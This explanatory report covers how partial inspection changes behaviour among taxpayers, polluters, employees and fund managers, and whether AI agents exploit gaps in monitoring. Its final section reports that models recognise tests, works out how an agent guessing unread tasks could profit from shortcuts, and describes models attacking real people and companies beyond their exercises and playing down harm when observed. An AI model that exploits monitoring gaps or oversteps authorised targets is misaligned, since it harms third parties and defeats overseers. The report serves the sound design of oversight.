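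Pure targeting found more than three times as much tax as random selection, but its estimate of total underpayment was off by 16.4% on average. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced that error to 6.1% and cost little or no revenue, since the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

The last row is the method Henderson and colleagues propose, which groups returns by predicted underpayment and gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, while leaving every return some chance. To estimate the total, the program divides each finding by the chance of selecting that return. In the invented firm's stratified design, a sensitive task has a one-in-five chance of inspection, so a fault found there counts as five. An ordinary task has a one-in-95 chance, so a fault found there counts as 95. These estimates are right on average, but a single lucky find can change them a lot.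 A second version of the method narrowed the spread from 31.0% to 24.5% by giving up about $1 million in revenue.

Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, some of which have a legal duty to produce statistically valid ones. A private firm might accept the bias in return for a smaller typical error. That error, which combines the average error with the spread (the square root of the sum of their squares), is about 10% for targeting with a random share, compared with 31% for the proposed method. The more accurate estimate relies on a model's predictions for unaudited returns, though, and could be badly wrong if those returns changed. The experiment also could not show whether taxpayers would have behaved differently under another audit policy.

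The IRS has since redesigned its research audits in a similar way. GAO's *Tax Gap* (May 2024) explains that AI models now help choose two samples. For the first, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of underpayment, then draws 1,500 at random from across the groups. For the second, it picks 2,500 from the remaining returns, choosing ones that are likely to produce a large change in tax.

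These samples are much smaller than the roughly 15,000 returns a year that Henderson and colleagues describe, so estimates for particular groups are less certain. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now include fewer than 500. Cutting a sample to a fifth of its size makes its sampling error about 2.2 times as large. The IRS is considering whether operational audits can fill such gaps.

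GAO criticised the IRS for abandoning the old method before evaluating the new one and for having no evaluation plan. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the IRS had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations in this and two related reports. The IRS's research group had also lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

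Random selection also cannot reveal problems that inspectors fail to recognise. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS adjusted the results of its research audits to account for underpayment that examiners had missed. According to GAO, this raised the estimate of how much individuals understate their tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, examiners found only about 52 cents of each understated dollar, even in audits designed to be thorough.

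### When the agent can predict the choice

A purely ranked list has another weakness. If an agent can work out what is on it, the agent can misbehave on work that won't be inspected. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, study this problem in organisations such as hospitals, where employees may look up confidential records. In their model, the auditor commits to a random pattern of inspections and a level of punishment. The attacker knows both and attacks whichever target benefits them most.

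An invented example shows why an inspector should randomise which task to check. Suppose the inspector can check either a payment task or an ordinary task, but not both. If the agent takes a shortcut and isn't caught, it gains 3 on the payment task or 1 on the ordinary one, and the firm loses the same amount. If the agent is caught on either task, it loses 1 and the firm gains 1.

| Chance of inspecting the payment task | Agent's average gain from a shortcut there | Agent's average gain from a shortcut on the ordinary task |
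|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

If the inspector always checks the payment task, which is the riskier one, the agent takes the shortcut on the other task and gains 1. If the inspector splits the checks evenly, the agent takes the shortcut on the payment task and still gains 1 on average. The inspector does best by checking the payment task two thirds of the time, which limits the agent's average gain to 0.33 on either task.

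Blocki and colleagues also account for limits on who can inspect what and for the harm punishment does to the employer. Some inspectors can check only certain targets, because they lack the expertise for others or because a manager reviews only their own staff. If the firm has three people who can judge database changes and each can inspect 60 a day, it can inspect at most 36% of 500 such changes, however many other reviewers it hires. Harsh rules create a fearful workplace, and the employer needs spare staff to cover suspensions, so the harshest punishment is not always best. The results can also get worse and then better again as punishment increases, so Blocki and colleagues' algorithm tries many levels instead of searching in one direction.

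Their attacker is well informed and always chooses the best target. An AI agent may know nothing about the audit pattern, but training can still lead it to take shortcuts on tasks that inspectors rarely check.

That also makes it risky to spread a small budget evenly. The firm's 200 inspections cover only 2% of all tasks, below the 11% needed to deter shortcuts when the penalty is nine times the gain. But 56 inspections would deter shortcuts in the 500 sensitive tasks, leaving 144 for the rest.

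*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) tested where to place audits, using small neural networks. In the game, a team earns a reward for each completed task, and any agent that sees an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it. Teams trained without audits learned to stay silent. The researchers then continued the training but penalized agents when an audit found that they had stayed silent about unsafe work.

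One method concentrates audits on one group of agents until that group learns to report regardless of what the other groups do. Its reports stop some unsafe tasks, so the other groups have less to gain from staying silent and need fewer audits. With the same budget, the rate of unsafe completions was 42 percentage points lower than under a method that balanced fines against what each possible coalition of agents could gain.

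Even with better placement, the team rarely stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while still completing at least 90% of the legitimate ones. It did both in only 22 of 192 runs with one version of the method and 26 of 192 with another. The game also lasts only one step and assumes an auditor can always tell whether an agent stayed silent about unsafe work.

### Which claims to audit

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who claim a benefit based on private information. One example is Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit rate for each type of claim. An audit always detects a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. If several outcomes are stable, the claimants settle on the one worst for the agency.

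Suppose a programme pays $100, $200 or $300, depending on need, and the penalty for a false claim is twice the payment. Someone entitled to $100 who claims $300 gets, on average:

300 − audit rate × 600

This falls below $100 when the audit rate exceeds one third. For false claims of $200, the rate has to exceed one quarter. Nobody gains by falsely claiming the smallest payment, so the agency doesn't need to audit claims for that amount.

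The agency should set its rates slightly above these thresholds. In a two-payment example from Das and colleagues, the threshold is 25%. At that rate, a claimant earns the same by lying as by being honest, so in the worst case everyone lies and the agency's average payoff is 0.25 per claimant. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the average payoff is almost 1.9.

If audits are expensive, the agency may do better to tolerate some lying. Das and colleagues find that, in this case, claimants entitled to more than a certain amount tell the truth, while those entitled to less make whichever false claim pays best.

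A fixed number of audits can also fail if many people lie at once, because the audits are spread over more high claims. In the three-payment example, suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 people are entitled to $100, 500 to $200 and 500 to $300. If everyone is honest, about 292 audits are enough to reach the required rates. But if everyone claims $300, those 292 audits cover only 3% of claims, and lying is very profitable. With up to 1,667 audits, however the agency allocates them, lying can remain worthwhile for each person as long as everyone else lies.

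Agents that share a model could overwhelm a fixed inspection budget in the same way. If an update leads them all to take the same shortcut, a firm that inspects 200 tasks a day will catch more shortcuts than before, but it will be less likely to inspect each one than when shortcuts were rare and inspectors could focus on them. A firm can reduce this risk by setting aside money for extra inspections when suspicious claims surge.

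Das and colleagues also find that reacting to the mix of claims gives the agency no advantage over the best fixed audit rates if each audit has a set price and larger claims do not carry disproportionately large penalties. This result assumes the agency already knows how many people are entitled to each payment. When it doesn't, Das and colleagues offer a method that learns good audit rates over repeated rounds. A firm that doesn't know its bad-task rate can likewise learn from what its inspections find, so the result doesn't conflict with the case for adaptive inspection.

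### Paying for a closer look

A firm can also build the choice of what to inspect into its contract with an AI provider. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a provider may secretly run a cheaper model than the client expects. In this setup, the client first gets a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few tests, then decides whether to buy a more detailed evaluation. The client pays the provider according to the results.

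Saig and colleagues assume that the provider chooses the model that earns it the most after computing costs. They also assume that better models are more likely to get good evaluations, and that the client can withhold payment but cannot fine the provider. The client commits to the whole contract in advance.

Even then, inspection can cost the client everything it would gain. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, which leaves 1 to share. The cheap signal is uninformative, so the client has to buy a detailed evaluation to know whether to pay. That evaluation costs 1, which leaves the client with nothing.

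A computer can find the best contract efficiently if there are only a few models to choose from, or if the two evaluations are independent and the client wants the provider to use its most expensive model. In the second case, the client needs to look more closely after at most one kind of first result. In general, even approximating the best contract can be computationally intractable. In tests on question answering and code generation, adaptive contracts did better than contracts that could not react to the first result.

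If the client inspects jobs at random, this model has no best contract, because the client can always save money by inspecting less and promising more for good work. Suppose the better AI model costs the provider 1 more per job. The client can inspect every job and pay 1 for each good one, inspect 10% and pay 10 for each good one it inspects, or inspect 0.1% and pay 1,000. The provider's average payment is the same in each case, but the client spends less on inspection as the rate falls.

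Few providers would trust a promise to pay 1,000 times the normal price after one job in 1,000. Saig and colleagues therefore consider contracts in which the client either cannot commit to an inspection rate or cannot pay more after an inspection than without one. Under either restriction, a best contract exists again, and random inspection can still save the client money.

### Choosing research to audit

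*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies several of these ideas to AI developers. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would answer without help from AI, to see whether they understood the work when they approved it. If they didn't, the developer would have to pause the work and any release that depends on it until they understood it.

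Auditors would follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases to find work to audit. They could choose work that is important or new, that comes from a part of the organisation they have not recently audited, or that automated measures suggest people barely reviewed. After preparing, they could cancel an audit if they found good evidence of understanding or little risk. They would have to complete any audits chosen at random, because cancelling those could distort the estimate they provide.

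The paper calculates how many random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one case where people fail to understand the work. If this happens in 25% of cases, 17 audits are enough, which the paper describes as a modest number for three months. A failure rate of 10% requires 44 audits, and 5% requires 90. Targeting matters more at these lower rates. If auditors used signs of weak review to find work with twice the average failure rate, they could need only 44 audits instead of 90 when the average is 5%.

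These calculations assume that failures are independent. If only one team has lost track of its work, most of the failures will be in that team, and a small random sample could miss it entirely. Auditing every part of the organisation in turn would help. The proposal is still untested, and according to the paper, no AI developer is known to have published a commitment to stop work when the people responsible cannot explain it.

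## How partial observation changes behaviour among people and firms

A firm usually leaves most of the work unobserved, however it chooses its inspections. The people doing the work may know this, and some may also know which part nobody will look at.

### Random, predictable and one-sided observation

Suppose a warehouse worker knowingly ships four damaged parcels a month. An inspector opens a random quarter of all parcels and recognises 90% of the damaged ones they open. The chance that the inspector catches the worker at least once is:

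1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.9)⁴ = 64%

Now suppose the inspector still opens a quarter of the parcels, but always the ones that leave in the first week of the month. A worker who knows this ships the damaged parcels in the other three weeks and never gets caught. If 300 parcels from the first week are all clean, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the damage rate, but only for that week.

An inspector can also look at every parcel but check only one thing about it. If they count the items without examining their condition, the audit rate is 100% but d is zero for damaged goods. An employer who sees only a worker's results, or only their methods, has a similar blind spot.

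*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a US rule that required investment funds to disclose their holdings every six months, as they stood on a single day. Because the day was predictable, managers could adjust their portfolios just before it and change them back afterwards, a practice known as window dressing.

### Why more information should help

Economic theory usually starts from the premise that imperfect information about a worker is better than none. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) studies an employer who sees a worker's results, which depend partly on luck, but not the worker's effort. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to try hard, while pay based entirely on results makes the worker's income depend on luck. The best contract is a compromise that pays more when the evidence suggests high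 effort.

Suppose a careful worker gets a good result 80% of the time and a careless worker 50% of the time. A supervisor also glances at the work and forms a favourable impression of 60% of careful workers and 50% of careless ones, whatever the result.

| Result | Supervisor's impression | Chance if the worker is careful | Chance if the worker is careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | 48% | 25% | 1.92 |
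| Good | Unfavourable | 32% | 25% | 1.28 |
| Bad | Favourable | 12% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Bad | Unfavourable | 8% | 25% | 0.32 |

Without the supervisor, the ratio is 1.6 for a good result and 0.4 for a bad one. The supervisor's glance is weak evidence, but it helps the employer tell bad luck from carelessness. The employer can therefore give the worker the same incentive with less exposure to luck, and both can be better off.

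Holmström proves that this works however noisy the extra signal is, provided that it adds something to what the result already shows. Economists call this the informativeness principle. With x for the result, y for the extra signal and e for effort, the signal is worthless only if:

probability of x and y, given e = (probability of x, given e) × (probability of y, given x)

Effort does not appear in the last term, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Holmström (2016) gives burglary insurance as an example in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. If good locks prevent break-ins but don't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no further information about the customer's precautions. The insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount for any break-in and cover the rest.

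The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain or to write into a contract, and it does not show how much the signal is worth. To save money, an employer can investigate only after bad results, or at random. Holmström notes that random checks work especially well when each check is accurate. If checks are perfect and penalties can be high enough, even a tiny chance of a check is enough, as in the inspection game.

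The employer also commits to the contract before the work begins. They can always write a contract that ignores the signal, so having the signal cannot make them worse off.

### What happens to work that nobody measures

Most jobs involve more than one kind of effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that rewarding the part of a job that an employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. In their example, production workers who earn a fixed amount per item may make more items of lower quality, or wear out shared machines.

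For a single task, their model gives a simple formula for the best bonus:

share of the result's value to pay the worker = 1 ÷ (1 + r × σ² × k)

Here r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes harder for the worker. If r and k are both 1, the best share is 100% when the task is measured perfectly, 50% when σ² is 1, and 10% when σ² is 9.

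The formula can't be applied to each task separately when two tasks compete for the same hours. A worker who earns more per hour from quantity than from quality will spend all their time on quantity. If the employer needs both, the two must pay the same per hour, and the poorly measured task limits how large either reward can be. If nobody can measure quality at all, the best bonus for quantity is zero. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why many firms pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output. Their explanation assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

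A bonus can also pay for worthless activity that looks like real work. Suppose real accounts are worth $1 each to a bank and fake ones are worth nothing, but the bank's records count both. Opening n thousand accounts of either kind costs an employee n²/2 thousand dollars' worth of effort. If the bank pays $1 per account, the employee opens 1,000 of each. The real accounts are worth $1,000, but the effort for both kinds also costs $1,000, so nothing is left for the bank and employee to share. At 50 cents per account, the employee opens 500 of each. The real accounts are then worth $500 and the total effort costs $250, which leaves $250 to share.

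Holmström's lecture describes how Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling more products to customers. As the bank raised the sales targets, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.

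Schools have had similar trouble with test scores. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. Holmström considers cheating a smaller issue than teaching to the test, which can crowd out social and other skills that are hard to measure.

The number of accounts opened at Wells Fargo and the test scores in Atlanta contained some information about people's work, so these cases don't contradict the informativeness principle. The damage came from tying too much reward to these measures. Besides reducing the reward, an employer can restrict competing activities or redesign jobs. Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, a firm could pay machine operators for output and give the people who maintain the machines a fixed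 wage.

### When to announce what will be checked

Sometimes an inspector does better by revealing what they will check. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains this using the example of deterring speeding.

Suppose a driver gains 1 for each kilometre of speeding where there are no police and loses 9 for each kilometre where there are. The driver no longer gains on average from speeding once the chance of getting caught on each kilometre reaches 10%.

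| Police coverage | Where drivers speed if the location is secret | Where drivers speed if the police announce it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | On all 100 km | On the other 95 km |
| 15 km | Nowhere | On the other 85 km |

If the police can cover 15 kilometres, they should keep the location secret, because the 15% risk deters speeding along the entire road. If they can cover only 5 kilometres, secrecy deters nobody, but announcing the location at least makes that stretch safer. The benefit may be large if the stretch runs past a school.

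Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning difficult may give up if a test could cover anything, so teachers should tell them exactly what to study. Students who learn easily will prepare for the whole subject, and telling them exactly what to study would lead them to study less of it.

An inspector with a small budget can also concentrate inspections in certain periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, find that the best policing strategy can include occasional periods of intense surveillance. Police who have the budget to patrol an average of 5 kilometres of road a day could instead patrol 11 kilometres on 45% of days. If they announce the days but not the locations, drivers have a reason to obey the limit along the whole road on those days. This prevents 45% of speeding, compared with 5% if the police patrol the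 same announced 5 kilometres every day.

### When an observer does better knowing less

Observation can backfire even when no bonus depends on it, because people also care about their reputations. Prat models an expert who wants to appear skilled, and distinguishes observing the expert's action from observing its consequence.

One of his examples can be retold with a fund manager who must decide whether to buy a share that is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all managers are skilled, though they don't know it. A skilled manager always recognises a share that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall. An unskilled manager guesses in both cases.

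The table shows the probability an investor would assign to the manager being skilled if managers followed their own judgement and the investor saw both the decision and the outcome.

| Decision | If the share rises | If the share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 67% | 50% |
| Don't buy | 0% | 50% |

Buying never looks worse than not buying and sometimes looks much better, so a manager will buy even when their own judgement is against it. If every manager does this, they are right only half the time, and the investor can't tell the skilled ones from the rest.

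If the investor sees only whether the decision was right, the manager's best strategy is to try to be right. The manager then follows their own judgement and makes the correct decision 62.5% of the time. The investor also learns about the manager's skill, because a correct decision raises the probability that the manager is skilled from its prior level to 60% and a wrong one lowers it to 40%.

Observing actions does not always cause this problem. In the same example, if skilled managers also recognised at least three quarters of the shares that will fall, a decision not to buy would no longer look so bad. Managers would follow their own judgement even when the investor could see their decisions. The investor should then look at the decision as well, because it gives more information about the manager's skill.

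Prat also finds that observing actions is safer when people can see the consequences, since an expert who ignores their own judgement is more likely to be proved wrong. This supports delaying disclosure until the outcome is known. Sweden, for instance, has a strong freedom of information law but doesn't let citizens demand information about a public decision before the government implements it. As possible evidence for the theory, Prat cites research from 1992 suggesting that US pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though pension investors discuss strategy directly with their managers. The comparison is consistent with conformity but doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

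Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that observing a decision's consequences can also distort the decision when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a bridge is safe. Closing a safe bridge does 1 unit of harm and opening an unsafe one does 100, so the expected harm is 10 units from opening it and 0.9 from closing it. An engineer who mainly wants a record of correct predictions will still open the bridge, because it is probably safe.

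Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, argues that an employer who can learn about performance more cheaply may find it harder to commit to threats. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who misses a target. If the employer knows nothing else about a worker who misses it, a replacement is probably better, so the threat is credible. But if the employer can easily find out that the worker is talented, it will want to keep that worker. Talented workers can foresee this, so they have less reason to try.

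Crémer and Prat reach different conclusions from Holmström because they make different assumptions about whether an employer or investor can promise to ignore harmful information. In Holmström's model, the employer can make that promise by signing a binding contract that sets pay for every combination of result and signal. In Crémer's model, the employer can renegotiate once the facts are known. In Prat's, the investor can't sign a long-term contract and will use whatever they learn to decide whether to keep the manager. People who can't promise to ignore information may be better off never receiving it. Holmström and Milgrom give the worker several tasks but keep the binding contract, so extra information does no harm as long as the employer uses it sensibly to set pay.

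### Cleaner air on every sixth day

Some of the best evidence on predictable observation comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures tiny particles in the air to decide whether counties meet national limits. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of its monitors operated only every sixth day. The EPA publishes the dates a year at a time.

Zou (2021) explains in *Unwatched Pollution* that a fixed schedule was cheaper to administer than a random one. The EPA estimated in 1993 that monitoring a site every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. Across roughly 600 sites, the less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year.

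Zou used 13 years of satellite measurements around 1,193 monitoring sites to find out what happened on the other five days. The satellite passed over every day at about 10:30 in the morning, regardless of the EPA's schedule. It measured particles in the whole column of air, so its readings are not identical to ground readings.

| Monitoring schedule or period | Extra pollution on days without scheduled monitoring |
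|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Every sixth day, after a month above the annual limit for fine particulates | More than 7% |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, which could be chance |
| Every day | None detected |
| Every sixth day, at sites that later closed | About 2.1% |
| The same sites after they closed | None detected |

The daily sites are a useful comparison because any ordinary six-day pattern in pollution should have appeared there too. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no regulatory limit. Polluters and local governments had no reason to make those readings look better.

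When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken measurements and barely changed on other days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it to unmonitored ones. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which were one in six, so if the other days were unaffected, monitoring reduced average pollution by only about 0.3%. It also made the official average about 1.3% too low, and that error could approach 6% after a highly polluted month.

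Local governments probably helped to coordinate these reductions. A county that fails to meet the limits faces stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway funding. When cities expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the warnings, so it can't explain the whole pollution gap.

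The gap was largest where people had both a reason and a way to respond. Counties with large gaps tended to have more pollution and a history of penalties. Many also had a high concentration of wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to adjust their output.

Monitoring every third day instead of every sixth seems to remove most of the gap, perhaps because short-term cuts become too inconvenient to repeat that often. But the problem may not disappear completely, because Zou found a response at third-day sites far from any daily monitor.

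Volkswagen is a more extreme case of a firm anticipating inspections. It sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars emitted far more on the road. Regulators could have tested every model without finding the problem if they always tested in the same recognisable way.

People under observation can sometimes switch off the monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, investigated whether local governments skipped pollution measurements when they expected bad air. They compared the times when monitors were shut down with the dates of air quality alerts, which local governments issue based on their own forecasts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a suspicious pattern of shutdowns around alerts. Under the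 auditors' rule for missing records, the missing readings would normally count as errors.

### Control as a sign of distrust

Observation might also reduce effort by offending people who would have worked well without it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a related idea in a laboratory game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal. The principal received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift.

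Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, the average gift was 12.2 points if the principal imposed the requirement and 25.1 if not. With a minimum of 20, the averages were 25.4 and 26.7. The requirement would always help the principal if every agent were selfish, because a selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one. The 5-point minimum did more harm because it prevented little selfish behaviour while still discouraging generous agents. Most agents who reacted negatively told Falk and Kosfeld that they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust.

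Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the versions with low and medium minimums, involving 364 people. The results "largely conflict" with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. The size of the reaction may therefore depend on who takes part, so an employer cannot assume that controls will reduce effort as much as in the first experiment.

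The game is also an imperfect test of inspection because the principal restricted what agents could do but did not check their work, and agents had no way to cheat. At the call centres Nagin and colleagues studied, cheating rose on average when checks seemed rarer, so any resentment of checks did not cancel their deterrent effect.

### Where bad behaviour moved and where it fell

Partial observation is most likely to shift bad behaviour elsewhere when people know what an inspector will examine and can easily change something else. Fund managers needed only a few trades to make their portfolios look better on the disclosure date. In Olken's road experiment, some corruption shifted from theft to jobs for relatives. Choosing villages at random would not have prevented this, because the gap was in what the auditors examined, not which villages they visited.

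Predictable observation can reduce bad behaviour when people can't easily compensate by behaving worse elsewhere. The six-day schedule lowered pollution on monitored days without a clear increase on the others, though the benefit was small and the official record was misleading. Announcing a check can also be worthwhile if the inspector has too few resources to deter people everywhere, or cares much more about one part of the work than the rest.

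A larger reduction requires people to be unsure which work an inspector will examine, and to expect a high enough chance of detection and penalty that cheating isn't worthwhile. Inspectors also have to examine the parts of the work that matter, or the employer has to keep rewards low enough that people don't neglect what isn't measured.

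## Whether AI systems use gaps in observation

Polluters could look up the EPA's monitoring days, and fund managers knew the disclosure date. It is harder to establish whether an AI agent would use a gap in the same way, because there is rarely an independent record, like Zou's satellite data, of what agents do when no monitor reads their work. The argument that cheap, partial observation invites concealment by AI systems has four premises:

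1. The agent can tell when nobody is observing it.
2. It has something to gain by acting differently then.
3. It can do so without leaving signs elsewhere.
4. Training or selection has not removed the tendency.

All four conditions have to hold for the same agent on the same task. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen. They probably aren't independent, because a more capable agent is likely to be better both at recognising its situation and at leaving no signs.

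### What an agent can tell about its observers

Most of the evidence on the first premise concerns a related question, whether models recognise tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and examined their full chains of thought. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other six models in less than 10%. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, but it identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

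A careful evaluator can make tests harder for models to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal traffic. If the same share applied to the invented firm's 10,000 daily tasks, its agents would show signs of this belief in 76 real tasks a day.

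Recognising a test doesn't tell an agent which ordinary tasks go unread. People usually look closely at tests, so an agent that behaves well only in them makes the test results misleading without exploiting a gap in observation. If a random number generator chooses which tasks are read, the agent has no pattern to recognise, but if coverage depends on the kind of work, it may be able to work out the gaps from the program it is running in. Anthropic accepted in April that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

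Even a poor guess can be enough. Suppose the firm reads 22% of the tasks in one half of its work and none in the other half, for an average of 11%. With d at 0.9, it catches about 20% of shortcuts in the covered half. When the penalty is nine times the gain, a shortcut pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If the agent guesses which half it is in and is right with probability p, its chance of getting caught after guessing "not covered" is:

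(1 − p) × 20%

This is below 10% whenever p is above one half, so any guess better than a coin toss makes shortcuts worthwhile. If the firm instead reads 44% of the covered half, shortcuts are worthwhile only if the guess is right more than 75% of the time. Spreading the same number of inspections over all the work would make guessing useless.

### What changes when researchers mention an observer

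The second premise is that behaviour depends on observation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested this by putting hints in questions and, in one condition, telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning. The models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of 1,911 trials with this notice, compared with 20.7% without it. If the trials were independent, the notice is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than about four percentage points. When asked afterwards, the models confirmed seeing the hint 99.4% of the time. The paper interprets their earlier silence as deliberate, but a model could also ignore a hint at first and find it only when someone points to it.

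This result counts against the second premise, since an agent that doesn't respond to an observer has no reason to treat unobserved work differently. But the experiment measured what models disclosed, and they might respond more when observation could interfere with something they are trying to do.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving agents one of five descriptions of their situation, with 20 sessions for each. Some agents read that university researchers were recording and evaluating them, and others that they were in a closed sandbox with no researcher observing. Other versions left out the university or replaced the human observers with an AI. Twenty sessions can reveal a change in how agents usually express themselves, but are too few to study rare misconduct. Even if all 20 showed no misconduct, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

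Telling an agent that nobody is watching also differs from not watching it, since ordinary unread work comes with no such assurance. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person who hears this has to decide whether to believe it, and may become more candid or more guarded. An agent might likewise take an emphatic promise of privacy as a sign that it is being tested.

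The clearest sign that AI systems respond to being observed comes from Anthropic's September assessment of its cybersecurity incidents. Researchers paused the record of Mythos 5's attack at many points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. It acknowledged that it might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic says the effect is not large but suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. Staying quiet could help the model continue the task, since admitting harm could lead someone to stop it. The test measured only what Mythos 5 admitted, so it does not show that the model would act worse in private.

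### The Mythos 5 attack during a UK test

A separate incident at UK AISI provides more evidence about what drives such behaviour. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and disabling some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise.

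Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to stay within the model's limits. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task while another model simulated its tools, so it could do no real harm. The researchers ran this 25 times for each number of clarifications tested. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

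After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would cause harm and was outside the task, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, though its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test.

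Anthropic got a different result when it replayed Mythos 5's attack in one of its own incidents. Evidence suggesting that the target was real barely changed what the model did, but telling it so unambiguously in one line stopped the original attack every time. In 22% of those runs, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, and 40% when it came three turns earlier. UK AISI's clarifications were in a summary of past work, so the model's later steps may have weakened their effect, but the attacks and the wording also differed.

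Neither experiment shows whether Mythos 5 exploits gaps in monitoring, because the researchers varied whether the target was real, not whether anyone was watching. Mythos 5 kept attacking in conditions where it could say that attacking was wrong, but an agent that never intends to hide anything could do the same.

### Concealment, carelessness and eagerness

Misconduct in unobserved work can have several causes, and they predict different patterns.

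| Cause | When misconduct should become more common |
|---|---|
| Concealment | When the agent expects nobody to look |
| Carelessness | When nothing draws its attention to a limit or a possible harm |
| Eagerness to finish | When it can't complete the task by legitimate means |

Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company looks mostly like carelessness. The model recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. It acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, with the actions mostly limited to reading, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

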